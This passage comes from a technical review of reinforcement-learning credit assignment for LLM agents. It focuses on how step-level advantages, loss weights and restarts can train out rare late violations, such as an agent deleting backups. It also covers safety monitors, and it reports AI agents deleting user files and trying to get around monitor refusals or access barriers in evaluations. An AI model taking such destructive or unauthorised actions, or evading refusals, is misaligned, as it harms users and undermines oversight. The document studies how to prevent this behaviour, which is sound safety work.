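Their method, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), pulls the average return $\bar G_{s,u}$ of each action $u$ towards the average $\mu_s$ of the whole state:

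$$\hat G_{s,u} = \mu_s + \frac{n_{s,u}}{n_{s,u} + \kappa}\left(\bar G_{s,u} - \mu_s\right)$$

The pull is stronger when the agent took the action fewer times ($n_{s,u}$), and $\kappa$ sets its overall strength. ECPO then normalises the results across actions and multiplies them by a weight of at most $B_s/(B_s + W_s)$, where $B_s$ is the variance in returns between different actions and $W_s$ is the variance among attempts that took the same action. In the example, the weight accounts for nearly all of the reduction in B's advantage. With $\kappa = 2$, normalising the adjusted averages would still give B an advantage of +1.34, but the weight of only 0.02 reduces it to less than 0.03.

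In October 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, derived a similar weight from a stated objective. They look for the factor $w$ that brings GiGPO's step advantage closest to the true one, measured by average squared error. If the attempts through a state are independent samples, the answer is

$$w^*(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}$$

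where $R$ is the return. The weight is near 1 if the choice of action explains most of the differences in return, and near 0 if later events explain them. In one household task, the agent had to cool a pot but washed it instead. Four visits to the same state included this mistake, and one of those attempts later succeeded anyway. GiGPO gave the useless washing an advantage of 4.13 in the successful attempt, which AdaStep reduced to 0.86.

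In another case, the agent made the same correct click in two attempts in the online shop. GiGPO gave the click an advantage of 3.33 in the attempt that finished after 8 steps and −1.51 in the one that finished after 23, partly because discounting favours the shorter attempt. AdaStep gave it 1.07 in the shorter attempt and 0.35 in the longer one.

The table shows success rates in percent from their experiments, with ALFWorld scores for tasks of the kind used in training.

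| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | HGPO | AdaStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 71.1 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 38.8 | 64.6 | 43.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 70.4 | 78.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 80.5 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 82.4 |

GiGPO still usually beats GRPO by a wide margin, but it made no difference for the smallest model on ALFWorld. The refinements usually add a few points. The table omits ECPO, which in its paper's experiments beat GiGPO by 5.2 and 7.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.1 and 2.3 points at 7 billion. ALFWorld is also becoming too easy to show differences between methods. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, completed about 96% of the same tasks without training on them.

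Both corrections have trouble with rare violations. AdaStep can estimate its weight only if the group contains at least two different actions and at least two returns for each, so it can't do this when a deletion occurs only once. It then keeps GiGPO's step advantage at full strength because that gave the best task success. As a result, a lucky deletion keeps its inflated credit.

ECPO would suppress that credit, but it could also suppress the blame for the deletion. Suppose all eight attempts in the running example pass through the same state, and the deletion lowers the score by 1 point. Most of the variation in score comes from whether the seven clean attempts passed the tests, so ECPO's weight is at most 0.09 and the step-level signal against the deletion nearly disappears, even if the violation was detected with certainty. Computing a separate step advantage for violations would fix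 this. Every deletion counts as a violation and every alternative as clean, so the weight would no longer depend on the test results.

### Credit that turns against tool calls

Advantages can also discourage tool use in general. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied agents trained with a single final reward, in which all of an episode's tokens share one advantage. Consider a group with both successes and failures. If $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per step in successful and failed attempts, the total credit on tool calls is

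$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^+ - \bar m^-\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of tokens and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward across steps. The total is negative whenever failed attempts spend more tokens per step on tool calls, even if most attempts succeed. If the four successful attempts in the original example wrote 50 such tokens per step and the four failed ones wrote 80, the advantages on tool calls would add up to −7,200 before dividing by $N$.

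Failed attempts tend to contain more tool calls, because agents retry after a tool error. Averaging the loss over all tokens gives those longer attempts more influence. In one 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a code tool, accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools, while a growing share of its tool calls failed.

A negative total doesn't prove that training suppresses tool use. After a tool error, every available action has a lower expected return, and lowering all their advantages by the same amount doesn't favour any of them on average. With a limited number of attempts, though, the updates reduce the probability of whichever calls the agent happened to make, which may include good ones. Comparing actions taken from the same state would remove this effect where enough attempts share that state.

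The paper's remedy adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token in a group, so that their average rises to zero. It also compares attempts with and without tools, and retrains the model on calls from successful attempts. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter one.

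This remedy could interfere with safety training. Most violations are tool calls, so safety penalties make the average advantage of tool calls more negative. Raising the advantages of all tool calls to compensate would cancel part of the penalty for the deletion. A developer could avoid this by calculating the increase from the task reward alone and subtracting the safety penalty afterwards.

### Step-level credit in safety monitors

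The clearest safety experiments with step-level advantages train monitors that judge an agent's actions. StepSafe, a monitor from Gu and colleagues, trains on recorded episodes. The monitor's judgments don't change the recorded actions, so several of its responses can share an identical history, even at step 52.

Gu and colleagues found that assigning credit more finely did not help by itself. Monitors trained with GiGPO or with rewards normalised across all the steps of a task let more harm through than a monitor trained with one score per run. The monitor trained by comparing only responses to the same history did best, letting harm through in 26.4% of unsafe episodes, compared with 31.5% for the monitor trained with one score per run. Part of this difference reflects greater caution, since it also interrupted more safe episodes. On a measure that combines both kinds of error, its lead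 was only 1.6 points out of 100.

Late steps can still have too few responses to compare, because a run ends when the monitor intervenes. If each of eight runs had a 4% chance of a false alarm at every step, only about one would reach step 52. StepSafe assigns an advantage of zero when a step has only one response.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, use the return from a step onward for a different purpose. Their monitor keeps running notes on facts that matter for security, such as an earlier request for a confidential file, and consults them before approving each action. A note can be useless now and essential ten steps later, so the reward for the notes at step $t$ counts later verdicts too:

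$$R_{\text{mem}}(t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict } k \text{ is correct}]$$

With $\gamma = 0$, which ignores later verdicts, 12.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 8.3% with $\gamma$ between 0.25 and 0.5, but rose to 16.7% with $\gamma = 0.99$, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise from distant steps. These rates would fit a test of 24 attacks, in which case they differ by only one or two successful attacks. The attacks were also short, averaging 3.4 turns. With $\gamma = 0.25$, a verdict three steps later has less than 2% of the weight of an immediate one, so the monitor could not learn at this setting to keep a note from step 2 that matters at step 52.

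### Tests on the acting agent

Much less evidence exists on the agent that takes the actions. SafeSearch comes closest, since PPO turns its query rewards into step-level advantages, but its agents searched at most three times. RLVP penalises individual steps without estimating which earlier decisions led to them. When Çağatan and Zhao trained agents in Absent Supervisor with GiGPO, the violations continued because the reward itself favoured the hazardous path. No published experiment appears to have compared how often agents commit late violations when trained on the same safety signal with shared versus step-level advantages.

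*Beyond Task Completion* (a recent paper on training safe computer-use agents, not the airline study with the same short title described earlier) divides each episode's credit across its steps instead of computing a separate advantage for each step. Every episode has the same total weight, so each step in a long episode counts for less, just as it does with per-episode averaging.

An experiment without weight updates suggests that step-level information may sometimes be unnecessary. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash played five simple games in which some actions were dangerous. After every three attempts, the model reflected on what had gone wrong and used its conclusions in later attempts. One bit per episode, indicating whether anything dangerous had happened, led to the same final behaviour as feedback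 that identified the step, though sometimes one round later. A capable model can often guess which of a few moves was dangerous, whereas gradient training on a shared penalty can separate the harmful step from the others only by comparing many episodes.

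## Giving chosen steps more weight in the loss

Step-level advantages need other attempts to compare with, and late in an episode there are often none. A cheaper method keeps the single advantage that GRPO computes for the episode and multiplies it by a different weight at each step:

$$\tilde A_{i,k} = w_{i,k}\, A_i$$

Ordinary GRPO sets every weight to 1. A developer can instead set each step's weight by its position, a judge model's score or an estimate of how much the step mattered. If step 52 of the running example has a weight of 5, the noise from the attempt's other steps falls from about 7.7 to about 1.5 times the deletion's gradient.

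### A larger weight keeps the sign

The deleting attempt passed the tests, so with the task reward alone its advantage is +1. A weight of 5 raises this to +5 at step 52, and the update reinforces the deletion five times as strongly. The weight helps only if the advantage is negative. With a penalty of 1 on the episode's score, the advantage is −0.77, and the same weight makes it −3.9. With a penalty of 0.2, the advantage is still +0.68, and the weight makes it +3.4.

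Averaging over many groups doesn't solve this. On average, outcome training neither favours nor discourages a deletion that has no effect on success, but a weight on the deletion alone upsets that balance. Let $p$ be the probability of deleting at this point and $\bar A$ the average advantage of the attempts that reach it. The average update then contains an extra term:

$$(w - 1)\,\bar A\,\nabla_\theta p$$

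A weight $w$ above 1 makes the deletion more likely when attempts that get this far tend to score above their group's average, as when the agent has a working bug fix at step 52. It makes the deletion less likely in attempts that are likely to fail. Training would therefore teach the agent to delete backups when the work is going well.

### Weighting late steps

Giving every late step the same extra weight avoids this problem, because it scales the deletion and its alternatives at step 52 equally. However, it also magnifies the noise from harmless late steps.

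Suppose steps 41 to 60 of a 60-step episode get a weight of 5 and the rest keep a weight of 1. If the steps' gradients are about equal in size and unrelated, the noise from an episode grows by a factor of $\sqrt{540/60} = 3$. The signal from a violation in the last 20 steps grows fivefold, so its signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of 5/3. The signal from a violation in the first 40 steps doesn't change, so its ratio falls to a third of what it was.

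If the hazard is constant, about two thirds of first violations fall in the first 40 steps. The weighting then multiplies the average signal by only about 2.3, and it multiplies the noise by more. It helps on average only if more than half of the violations fall in the last third of the episode, and the studies of timing described earlier don't show that.

### Keeping the episode's total constant

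Raising some weights without lowering others also gives the whole episode more influence. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) avoid this by redistributing a fixed total weight among the steps. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld using GPT-5.4's judgments instead of the benchmark's test results. GPT-5.4 wrote criteria for each task, judged whether each attempt met them, and cited the steps responsible. An attempt's reward was the number of criteria it met minus the number it failed, divided by the number that applied.

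The quality $Q_{i,k}$ of a step is the share of the criteria citing it that the attempt passed. Steps that no criterion cites get the average quality of the cited steps. The weight is $Q_{i,k}$ if the attempt's advantage is positive or zero and $1 - Q_{i,k}$ if it is negative, so good steps get more of the credit and bad steps more of the blame. The advantage of each token in step $k$ is then

$$\tilde A_{i,k} = A_i \cdot \frac{N_i\, w_{i,k}}{n_{i,k} \sum_j w_{i,j}}$$

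where $n_{i,k}$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N_i$ the number in all steps. Added up over the tokens, the advantages come to $A_i N_i$, the same as in GRPO. A step's share of that total depends on its weight but not its length, so a short deletion command can count as much as a long piece of reasoning.

Suppose the only failed criterion in the deleting attempt concerns the backups and cites step 52, while the passed criteria cite nine other steps. The remaining 50 steps then have a quality of 0.9. If the attempt's advantage is −0.77, the deletion gets about −7.7, the nine good steps get 0 and the other 50 keep −0.77, as a developer would want.

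If the attempt's advantage is +1, the deletion gets 0, so the rule no longer reinforces it but cannot make it less likely either. Gandhi and colleagues count this as a strength because a mistaken judge cannot cause steps in a good attempt to be penalized, but it is a limitation for safety training. One attempt in their logs failed three of its five criteria and still had a positive advantage because the rest of its group did worse. Its two lowest-rated steps got less credit than the others, but the update still made them more likely.

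The rule can also fail when the only fault is a single rare violation. Gandhi and colleagues drop every criterion that all attempts in the group passed. If the eight attempts are flawless except for one deletion, only the criterion about backups remains. The only step cited for it is step 52, which has a quality of 0, and the uncited steps also get 0. All 60 steps then have the same weight, so the blame again spreads evenly over the episode.

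Redistributing credit raised the share of completed tasks from 82.1% to 85.3% on AppWorld's standard test set and from 59.3% to 61.5% on the harder one. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so gains of this size are uncertain. With a fixed list of 21 criteria instead of task-specific ones, redistributing credit raised the share by 0.8 percentage points on the standard set and lowered it by 1.1 on the harder one. The agent soon passed nearly all the fixed criteria. When all verdicts on an attempt agree, there is nothing to redistribute, and by the last quarter of training they agreed on 92% of attempts.

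One of the fixed criteria, which is close to a safety rule, requires the agent not to print passwords, tokens or other secrets. The untrained model failed it in 81.8% of attempts. Redistributing credit helped most clearly on this criterion during training. But the same judge supplied both the reward and this measurement, on the training tasks, and the violation was much more common than the rare ones this report is about. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that better results don't prove that the credit reached the right steps.

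### Choosing the steps

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a direct test of whether it matters which steps get the weight. Its method, GACA, mixes GRPO's shared advantage $A^E$ with GiGPO's step-level advantage $A^S$, which compares visits to the same state:

$$\tilde A_{i,k} = (1 - \lambda_{i,k})\,A^E_i + \lambda_{i,k}\, A^S_{i,k}, \qquad \lambda_{i,k} = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_{i,k},\ 1)$$

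The score $c_{i,k}$ measures how surprising the model's output was at that step. It is the average negative log-probability of the step's tokens, divided by the mean of that value over the episode's steps. GACA mixes two estimates, so it can change the sign of a step's advantage, which a positive multiplier cannot do.

The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

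| How the two advantages are mixed | Success |
|---|---|
| Shared advantage only | 85.94% |
| Step-level advantage only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mix ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 93.05% |
| Fixed mix near GACA's average ($\lambda = 0.75$) | 92.41% |
| GACA | 96.88% |
| GACA with its scores shuffled within each episode | 88.54% |

Shuffling reassigns each episode's scores to the wrong steps. This lowered performance by 8.34 points and did worse than not varying the weights, so badly placed weights can be harmful. The figures average three evaluations of a checkpoint chosen for its high score, which gives little information about how much training runs differ.

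Surprise is a sign that the agent had a real choice. In a separate check, two fresh samples led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising steps and 10.4% at the less surprising ones. Surprise is a weaker guide to rare violations. An action with a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 6.9 to a step's negative log-probability, but only 0.035 per token when averaged over a 200-token step. A habitual violation would add even less, because the agent already gives it a high probability.

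Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, use a judge to choose the steps. Sixteen attempts at a task compete in a knockout tournament, and the judge marks the steps that were pivotal to each win. Marks from later rounds count for more, since the opponents are stronger. If $g_{i,k}$ is the resulting score, scaled so that the top step in an attempt has about 1, the advantage is

$$\tilde A_{i,k} = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_{i,k}$$

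This can double a positive advantage but never changes a negative one. On a travel-planning benchmark, removing the step scores lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average win rate against a reference from 55.4% to 48.6%. The judge agreed fairly well with human annotators about which steps were pivotal (F1 of 79.5 on 200 comparisons), but "pivotal" meant that a step helped an attempt win. If deleting the backups freed the disk space the build needed, a judge could reasonably label the deletion pivotal, raising its advantage from +1 to +2.

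Comparing several attempts can remove some undeserved credit. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a search agent summarises its work as it goes and cites the steps that mattered. In a successful attempt, cited steps get extra weight unless a failed attempt at the same task cited a matching step. In a failed attempt, the extra weight goes only to steps that at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cited. On a benchmark of difficult search questions, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. However, a deletion that occurs in only one of eight attempts would still get extra positive weight if that attempt succeeded and the agent cited the deletion.

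*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some steps a weight of zero. The agent reviews an attempt, identifies the step where it went wrong and tries again from there with written advice. The two attempts are identical before that step, so the training code masks the shared steps out of the loss. Shi and colleagues argue that the shared steps can't show which continuation was better. That is true of the pair, but other attempts in the group began differently, and comparing with them could show whether the shared beginning was good.

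Masking seems promising for late violations. If a second attempt branched off at step 52 and left the backups alone, only nine steps of the deleting attempt would remain in the loss, and the noise from its other steps would fall from 7.7 to about 2.8 times the deletion's gradient. However, masking would also remove the plan at step 2 from the loss, so the plan would not be penalized. The deleting attempt also passed the tests, so an agent reviewing its work for task errors would probably not retry it.

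Masking had a small measured benefit. Without it, the average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 0.928 to 0.914 on ALFWorld, from 0.663 to 0.649 on the online shop WebShop, and from 0.385 to 0.378 on simulated science tasks. Removing any other part of the method lowered the reward more.

None of these four experiments counted safety violations. They rewarded task success or quality and selected steps for their relevance to it. Violations could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same even where task results improved.

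### Withholding credit from a faulty step

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a 397-billion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a rule that deals with the sign problem. During agent training, a program checks each message for errors such as malformed output, invalid tool arguments and repeated failed calls. Each message then gets a weight between −1 and 1, which applies only if the episode's advantage is positive:

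$$\tilde A_{i,k} = \begin{cases} w_{i,k}\, A_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{if } A_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A weight of 0 removes the faulty message's credit, and a negative weight penalizes the message. The rest of the successful episode keeps its credit. In the running example, a weight of −1 gives the deletion a credit of −1, while the bug fix keeps its +1.

The table compares the advantage of the deletion under each rule, assuming the judge or program marks step 52. In the first column, the episode's score is the task reward alone. In the second, it also includes a penalty of 1.

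| Rule | Task reward only | With episode-level penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | +1 | −0.77 |
| Weight of 5 on step 52 | +5 | −3.9 |
| DRACO's redistribution | 0 | −7.7 |
| ArenaFlow, if the judge calls the deletion pivotal | +2 | −0.77 |
| *Intern-S2-Preview*'s rule, weight −1 | −1 | −0.77 |

Reversing the credit at step 52 is simpler than subtracting a fixed penalty there because it needs no tuning. When the deleting attempt is the only success among the eight, its advantage is 2.65, so a fixed penalty has to exceed 2.65 to make the advantage at that step negative, whereas a weight of −1 changes it to −2.65.

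The correction fades as the agent masters the task, however. Suppose a deletion has no effect on success, and a fraction $q$ of attempts pass, both overall and among those that reach step 52. In a large group, the deletion's average advantage is then lower than that of the alternatives by

$$(1 - w)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

With a weight of −1, this is 1.0 when half the attempts pass, 0.6 when 90% pass and 0.2 when 99% pass. If every attempt passes, all advantages are zero, so the weight has no effect. An agent that always solved the task and always deleted the backups would never learn to stop deleting them. A fixed penalty of 2 per violating step would keep its full strength in all these cases.

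Even a weight of 0 discourages a deletion that has no effect on success, because the alternatives keep their positive credit. But a weight of 0 may not be enough if the deletion helps the agent succeed. When the alternatives mostly fail, their advantages are negative, so an advantage of 0 still favours the deletion over them. DRACO's rule has the same weakness, because 0 is the lowest value it can give a step in an attempt with a positive advantage.

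*Intern-S2-Preview* reports reward curves that rise or recover over 160 updates on software, terminal and general tasks. The curves come from the complete training recipe, so they don't show how much the message weights contributed. The weights target formatting and tool errors, so using them for safety would require a check that recognises violations. That check would have the same problems with false alarms and missing context as a per-step penalty.

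### Large negative updates

Even with the right sign, a very large weight can destabilise training by producing large negative updates. The gradient for raising an action's probability vanishes as the probability approaches 1, but updates that lower it can keep reducing its logarithm without limit if the training code reuses old attempts. The problem is milder with fresh attempts, because an action that has become rare seldom appears in them.

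Shi and colleagues point out that making a wrong action less likely doesn't teach the model what to do instead, so the freed probability may spread over many poor alternatives. In their GRPO run on ALFWorld, the gradient's size spiked above 400 around step 190, and the model then drifted far from its starting point. They attribute this to failed attempts dominating the groups. Their remedy triples positive advantages and gives the best-scoring attempts in a group an advantage of 3. Removing this remedy lowered the ALFWorld reward from 0.928 to 0.881, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

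The same remedy would work badly with a safety penalty. With the task reward alone, it would raise the advantage of the successful attempt that included a deletion from +1 to +3 at every step. Rare violations also differ from groups full of failures. One deletion adds a few hundred negative tokens to a batch, and the model can learn what else to do from the clean attempts, so a moderate weight seems unlikely to cause this kind of collapse.

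The clipping in GRPO and PPO limits large updates only partly. For each token it uses the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

between the token's current probability and its probability when the agent generated it. With the common limit of 0.2, a token with a negative advantage gets no further push down once $r$ falls below 0.8. In the first update on a batch, $r$ is 1 everywhere and clipping does nothing, so a fivefold weight has its full effect. If the code makes several updates on the same batch, a heavily weighted token reaches the limit sooner, and a larger weight then adds little to the total change. A single large update can still jump past the limit, and clipping won't undo it.

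Ordinary clipping doesn't cap the loss when a token with a negative advantage has become much more likely since the agent generated it, so the loss keeps growing with $r$. A variant called dual clipping stops the update once $r$ exceeds a chosen value, which Gandhi and colleagues set to 3. Both kinds of clipping had little effect in their runs because the team used each batch only once.

In the reasoning stage of its training, *Intern-S2-Preview* multiplies each token's gradient by $r$, restricted to a fixed range, so every unmasked token keeps some influence on the update. This preserves more of the signal, but a strongly penalised token's probability would keep falling after ordinary clipping would have stopped it.

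The cap on the size of the whole gradient, which Gandhi and colleagues set to 1.0, still applies when $r$ is 1. It limits the damage from a huge weight by shrinking the entire update, including the contributions of the other episodes in the batch. Keeping the total per episode constant doesn't prevent huge weights, because each step gets more of the blame when fewer steps share it. If DRACO's rule put all the blame for the 60-step attempt on the deletion, the advantage at that step would be −0.77 × 60, or about −46.

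## Sampling more long or hazardous episodes

Penalties, step-level advantages and loss weights all need a violation to act on, and many batches contain none. If 0.5% of episodes contain a violation, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.995^8 \approx 3.9\%$$

In the other 96.1% of groups, all eight attempts have the same safety score. These zero-variance groups provide no training signal about the rule, though they may still provide one about the task. With eight groups in a batch, about 73% of batches contain no violation.

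Larger groups don't solve this, because grouping the same episodes differently doesn't add any violations. A group of 32 has a 15% chance of containing a violation, but it uses four times as many episodes as a group of 8.

Real rates can be far lower. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gave a 0.019% rate of destructive behaviour in an internal simulation, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If these are rates per episode, only about one in 660 groups of eight episodes would contain a destructive action, even at the higher rate.

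### Groups with nothing to compare

Zero-variance groups are common even with ordinary task rewards. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. All eight answers got the same reward in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found the same problem with safety rewards. They trained reasoning models on harmful requests, with a yes-or-no reward for a safe response. In about half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe. If a response is safe with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ contains both kinds is

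$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

This approaches zero when the model is nearly always unsafe or nearly always safe. Chen and colleagues worry about the unsafe end and regard the safe end as saturation. But the safe end also matters for an agent in heavy use, because at $p = 0.995$, 100,000 episodes a day would still include 500 violations.

The Beacon method gives the model a safe reference answer to each harmful request and trains the model to reproduce it, which provides a training signal even when all eight responses are unsafe. Beacon also drops the responses whose advantages differ least from one another. To limit needless refusals, it scores answers to harmless requests on usefulness and honesty as well as safety, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those requests.

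On Qwen3-8B, the average error across three sets of harmful requests and one test of needless refusals was 19.6% before training, 15.5% after GRPO and 1.9% after Beacon. Removing the reference answers raised Beacon's error to 4.7%. GDPO, the separate-normalisation method described earlier, had an error of 16.1%, no better than GRPO; rescaling cannot create a difference between eight identical scores.

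Beacon trains on single answers to chat prompts, and its remedy suits agents that usually act unsafely better than agents that usually act safely. An agent that already leaves the backups alone 99.5% of the time learns little from another example of doing so, unless the example comes from the kind of situation in which it fails.

Another option is to keep sampling until a group contains episodes with different scores, as DAPO does for task rewards. With groups of eight and a violation rate of 0.5%, that takes about 25 groups, or 200 episodes, per useful group. The filter also has to include the safety score. A filter based only on task reward would discard a group in which all eight attempts pass the tests and one deletes the backups.

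A group can also have mixed rewards and still miss a rare behaviour. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let $\mu$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $\tau$ the chance that it succeeds in some rare way, such as by asking the user before touching the backups. The chance that a group of $N$ attempts produces an update but contains no example of the rare behaviour is

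$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this probability is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. In a simplified model, Plyusov and colleagues show that such updates can move probability from the missing behaviour to the common solutions. A careful habit could therefore become less common even if it is never penalised.

F-GRPO multiplies each advantage in a group of attempts by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeeded and $\gamma$ is a setting, so groups with mostly successful attempts count for less. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

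Applying the same weight to a safety score would do harm. Suppose one attempt in eight breaks the rule and the code counts compliance as success. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight cuts that group's safety advantages to an eighth, even though groups like this one provide nearly all of the safety signal.

### Step limits and unfinished episodes

Training code usually stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 50, the deletion at step 52 cannot occur in training, but it could still occur if users later let the agent run longer.

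How the code handles the episodes it cuts off also matters. If it scores them as failures, their early steps stay in the data with a low advantage, which discourages slow, careful work as well as aimless work. If it discards them, the training data come only from shorter episodes. Suppose half of the tasks take 40 steps and half take 80, with a hazard of 0.1% at every step. In use, 5.8% of episodes contain a violation. With a limit of 60 steps and unfinished episodes discarded, the rate in training is 3.9%, and the training data contain no violations after step 40.

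A step limit can also hide violations by ending an episode before a safety check runs. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to plan the actions of simulated household robots. Episodes end after at most 30 steps, or sooner if the agent stalls or runs out of time. One safety check tests each proposed action. The other looks for hazards left behind, such as a running tap, but runs only after the agent has completed the task. If the step limit ends the episode first, a tap left on goes unrecorded. This second check accounted for 585 of the 853 violations detected.

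The limit probably did little harm, since the benchmark's example plans average 5.8 steps and never exceed 15. It would do more harm on tasks whose length is close to the limit.

### Sampling long episodes more often

The simplest way to get more late violations is to train on more long episodes. Whether this helps depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of a violation at each step. If the rate is 0.1% at every step, a 60-step episode is about six times as likely to contain a violation as a 10-step one, but it also takes six times as many steps to generate. The developer therefore gets no more violations from the same amount of compute.

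If the hazard instead climbs steadily from almost zero to 0.2% at step 60, the 60-step episode is about 32 times as likely to contain a violation, or five times as likely per step. Oversampling long episodes then yields more violations for the same number of steps. The studies of timing described earlier don't establish that real hazards rise this way.

Length averaging can cancel the benefit of sampling long episodes more often. It gives each token in a 60-step episode a sixth of the weight of a token in a 10-step episode, which offsets a sixfold increase in how often the developer samples 60-step episodes.

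A developer also can't set an episode's length directly, because it depends on what the agent does. Choosing tasks on which past episodes ran long selects for hard tasks and for tasks on which the agent repeated itself without making progress. No published experiment appears to have tested oversampling by length alone. If the GHOST experiment's results generalize, the alternative mentioned there, putting a long history before a short task, would take less compute.

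### Tasks in which the hazard arises late

Developers can also build the hazard into the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes doing this for a commercial coding model. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's own work, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. The hazard appeared partway through ordinary coding work, in files the model had reason to change. Building in the hazard lets developers decide how often it appears, instead of waiting for it to arise.

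Built-in hazards cover only what the developer thought of. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reportedly deleted most of the files in an investor's home directory during a cleanup task, after a sub-agent got the path wrong. A simulated user who edits files would not create that situation. The incident resembles the other deletions of July 2026, which OpenAI attributed to an honest mistake by the model. OpenAI had considered the general risk, and its system cards for GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI, 2025) and GPT-5.6 both include a section on avoiding data-destructive actions.

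The training of GPT-6 Astra was broader. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across tasks, and taught the model when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI then tested models in workplace simulations with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Without the written confirmation policy that users get by default, Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy, the rate was 0.0% for both models. It is unknown how much the penalties contributed to the drop from 2.9% to 0.0%, or to the drop in flags on internal coding tasks.

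### Restarting just before the hazard

If an agent has already deleted a backup directory once, the developer can save the environment and the conversation as they stood at step 50 of that episode and sample eight new continuations from there. Suppose 20% of the continuations contain the deletion. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one is then

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$$

Each continuation runs for about 10 steps, compared with 60 for a full episode. Getting one group with a violation therefore takes about 100 steps of generation, compared with about 12,000 when the agent starts from the beginning and commits a violation in 0.5% of episodes. The 100 steps don't include the work of finding the hazard.

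Restarting also solves the comparison problem that step-level methods have late in an episode. All eight attempts share the same history, so any difference in their safety scores must come from what happened after the restart. Leaving the first 50 steps out of the loss has the same drawback as R3L's masking, because training doesn't correct the plan made at step 2. To correct the plan, the developer would also have to restart from step 2, and violations are rarer in attempts that start there.

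OpenAI uses starting points of this kind to test models. In one evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, each episode begins right after a monitor refuses an action the agent requested. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of episodes and Astra in none. In another, each episode begins after the agent has met a barrier in the environment, such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of episodes and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both evaluations after training Astra, so they don't show the effect of training from such starting points.

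Saved states have practical limits. A developer can restore a simulated mailbox, but can't unsend a real email. A saved history also comes from an older version of the agent, and the current version may no longer get into that situation. Finally, continuations from one state tend to resemble one another. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, compare $N$ copies of one example with $N$ different examples whose gradients have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$. The variance of the average gradient falls to the following fraction of its value with copies:

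$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\bar\rho}{N}$$

Ten different examples with a correlation of 0.5 cut the variance to 55% of a single example's, while ten nearly identical ones barely cut it. It is therefore better to save many different hazardous states than to restart many times from the same one.

### SafeBranch

SafeBranch is the fullest test of restarts for safety training. Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-32B on household tasks for 608 episodes, at four settings of sampling randomness. The simulator used formal conditions to detect violations, such as wiping a running fan with a wet towel. After a violation, GPT-4o identified the step that caused it and wrote short advice. The simulator then returned to that step, and the agent chose again with the advice in its prompt.

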